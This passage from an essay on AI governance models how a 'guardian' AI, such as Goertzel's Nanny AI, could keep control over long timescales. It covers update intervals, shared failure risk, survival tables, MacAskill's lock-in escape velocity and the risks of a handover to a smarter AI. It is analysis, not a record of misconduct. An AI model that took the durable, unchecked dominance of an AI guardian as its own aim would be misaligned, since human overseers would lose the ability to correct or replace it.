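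Both can be right, and their dispute does not affect the claim about error correction. A file can stay identical for a billion years while the program in it becomes less suited to its surroundings. A frozen guardian would keep its goals exactly, but those goals contain words such as "human" and "harm", which it would have to apply to cases its training never covered. A guardian that kept learning would handle new cases better but would be more prone to the rot Hanson describes. *Survival Strategies* notes that surviving through intelligence runs into problems when the survivor can modify itself.

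New technology would also give attackers better tools against an old guardian. Goertzel's Nanny would prevent such technology, so freezing the guardian would also mean holding back part of science. Goertzel considered a permanent or very long restriction of that kind undesirable.

A simple model shows the trade-off. Let *u* be the chance that an update introduces a fatal shared fault. Suppose the yearly risk from being out of date starts at zero after each update and rises by *g* every year. With an update every *T* years, the average risk per year is:

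*u* / *T* + *g* × *T* / 2

The risk is lowest when *T* = √(2*u* / *g*). With invented values of one in 10,000 for *u* and one in a million for *g*, the best interval between updates is about 14 years, and the risk over 1,000 years is 1.4%. Updating every year would raise that risk to about 10%, and never updating would raise it to 39%. The real values are unknown, but never updating is best only if updates are extremely risky or the world around the guardian stops changing.

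MacAskill thinks the relevant kind of change might stop at what he calls technological maturity, when people and machines would have discovered more or less everything they could and no new invention could upset the existing order. That would make freezing safer, but the guardian would first have to survive all the inventions before that point.

### Why the shared rate has to keep falling

Even with the best interval between updates, the average risk per year in that model is constant, so failure eventually becomes nearly certain. The total risk over an unlimited future can stay finite only if the yearly shared risk keeps falling fast enough. Sandberg and Armstrong studied risks that decline as *t* raised to the power −*α*, and found that the total is finite if *α* is greater than 1. Extra copies can make up for a slower decline only if they fail independently.

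Suppose the shared risk is 0.001 in the first year. The chance of survival then depends on how the risk changes with the guardian's age *t* in years:

| Shared risk in year *t* | Survives 1,000 years | Survives a million years | Survives a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (constant) | 37% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 0.001 / √*t* | 94% | 14% | Practically zero |
| 0.001 / *t* | 99.3% | 98.6% | 97.9% |
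| 0.001 / *t*² | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

In the third row, the total risk still grows without limit, so the guardian cannot survive for ever, but the growth is so slow that it hardly matters within a billion years. In practice, a guardian would need a shared risk that falls at least roughly in inverse proportion to its age.

MacAskill calls a related idea lock-in escape velocity. A government that can very probably keep power for ten years uses them to secure the next 20, then uses those to secure 40, and so on. The risk per year falls steadily, but for the government to last indefinitely, the risk of each whole stage has to fall as well. If each stage has a 5% chance of failure, the chance of completing 20 stages, or about 10 million years, is 36%, and it keeps shrinking with each further stage. If the risk halves at every stage, from 5% to 2.5% and so on, the government has about a 90%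 chance of lasting for ever.

Software outages per Tandem system roughly halved between 1985 and 1989, on the fairest comparison of the two counts. If they had continued to halve every four years, such a system would have had about a 73% chance of never having another software outage. Four years of data are a poor basis for that forecast, and cloud services still had worldwide outages in 2026. Those services are larger and change much faster than Tandem's machines did, so their owners may have used gains in reliability to support growth rather than to reduce outages. The owners of a guardian AI could choose to use such gains to reduce outages.

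Engineering can't remove some shared risks. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that external threats, which strike every copy alike, will eventually limit any such scheme. Spreading the copies through space would reduce many of these threats, but the speed of light restricts how fast the number of copies can grow, and matter may not stay stable enough to store information for ever. Robin Hanson adds that even a power that dominated Earth would probably have to compete with alien civilisations in about a billion years.

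The requirement is much easier to meet if the guardian serves a limited term. To have a 99% chance of lasting 200 years, a guardian would need a shared risk of about one in 20,000 per year, and that risk would not have to fall over time. This favors Goertzel's temporary Nanny over a permanent one. But his Nanny's term ends when it hands control to a more intelligent AI. That handover would replace the whole system's software, goals and operators in a single planned change, and people would have no earlier handover to learn from.
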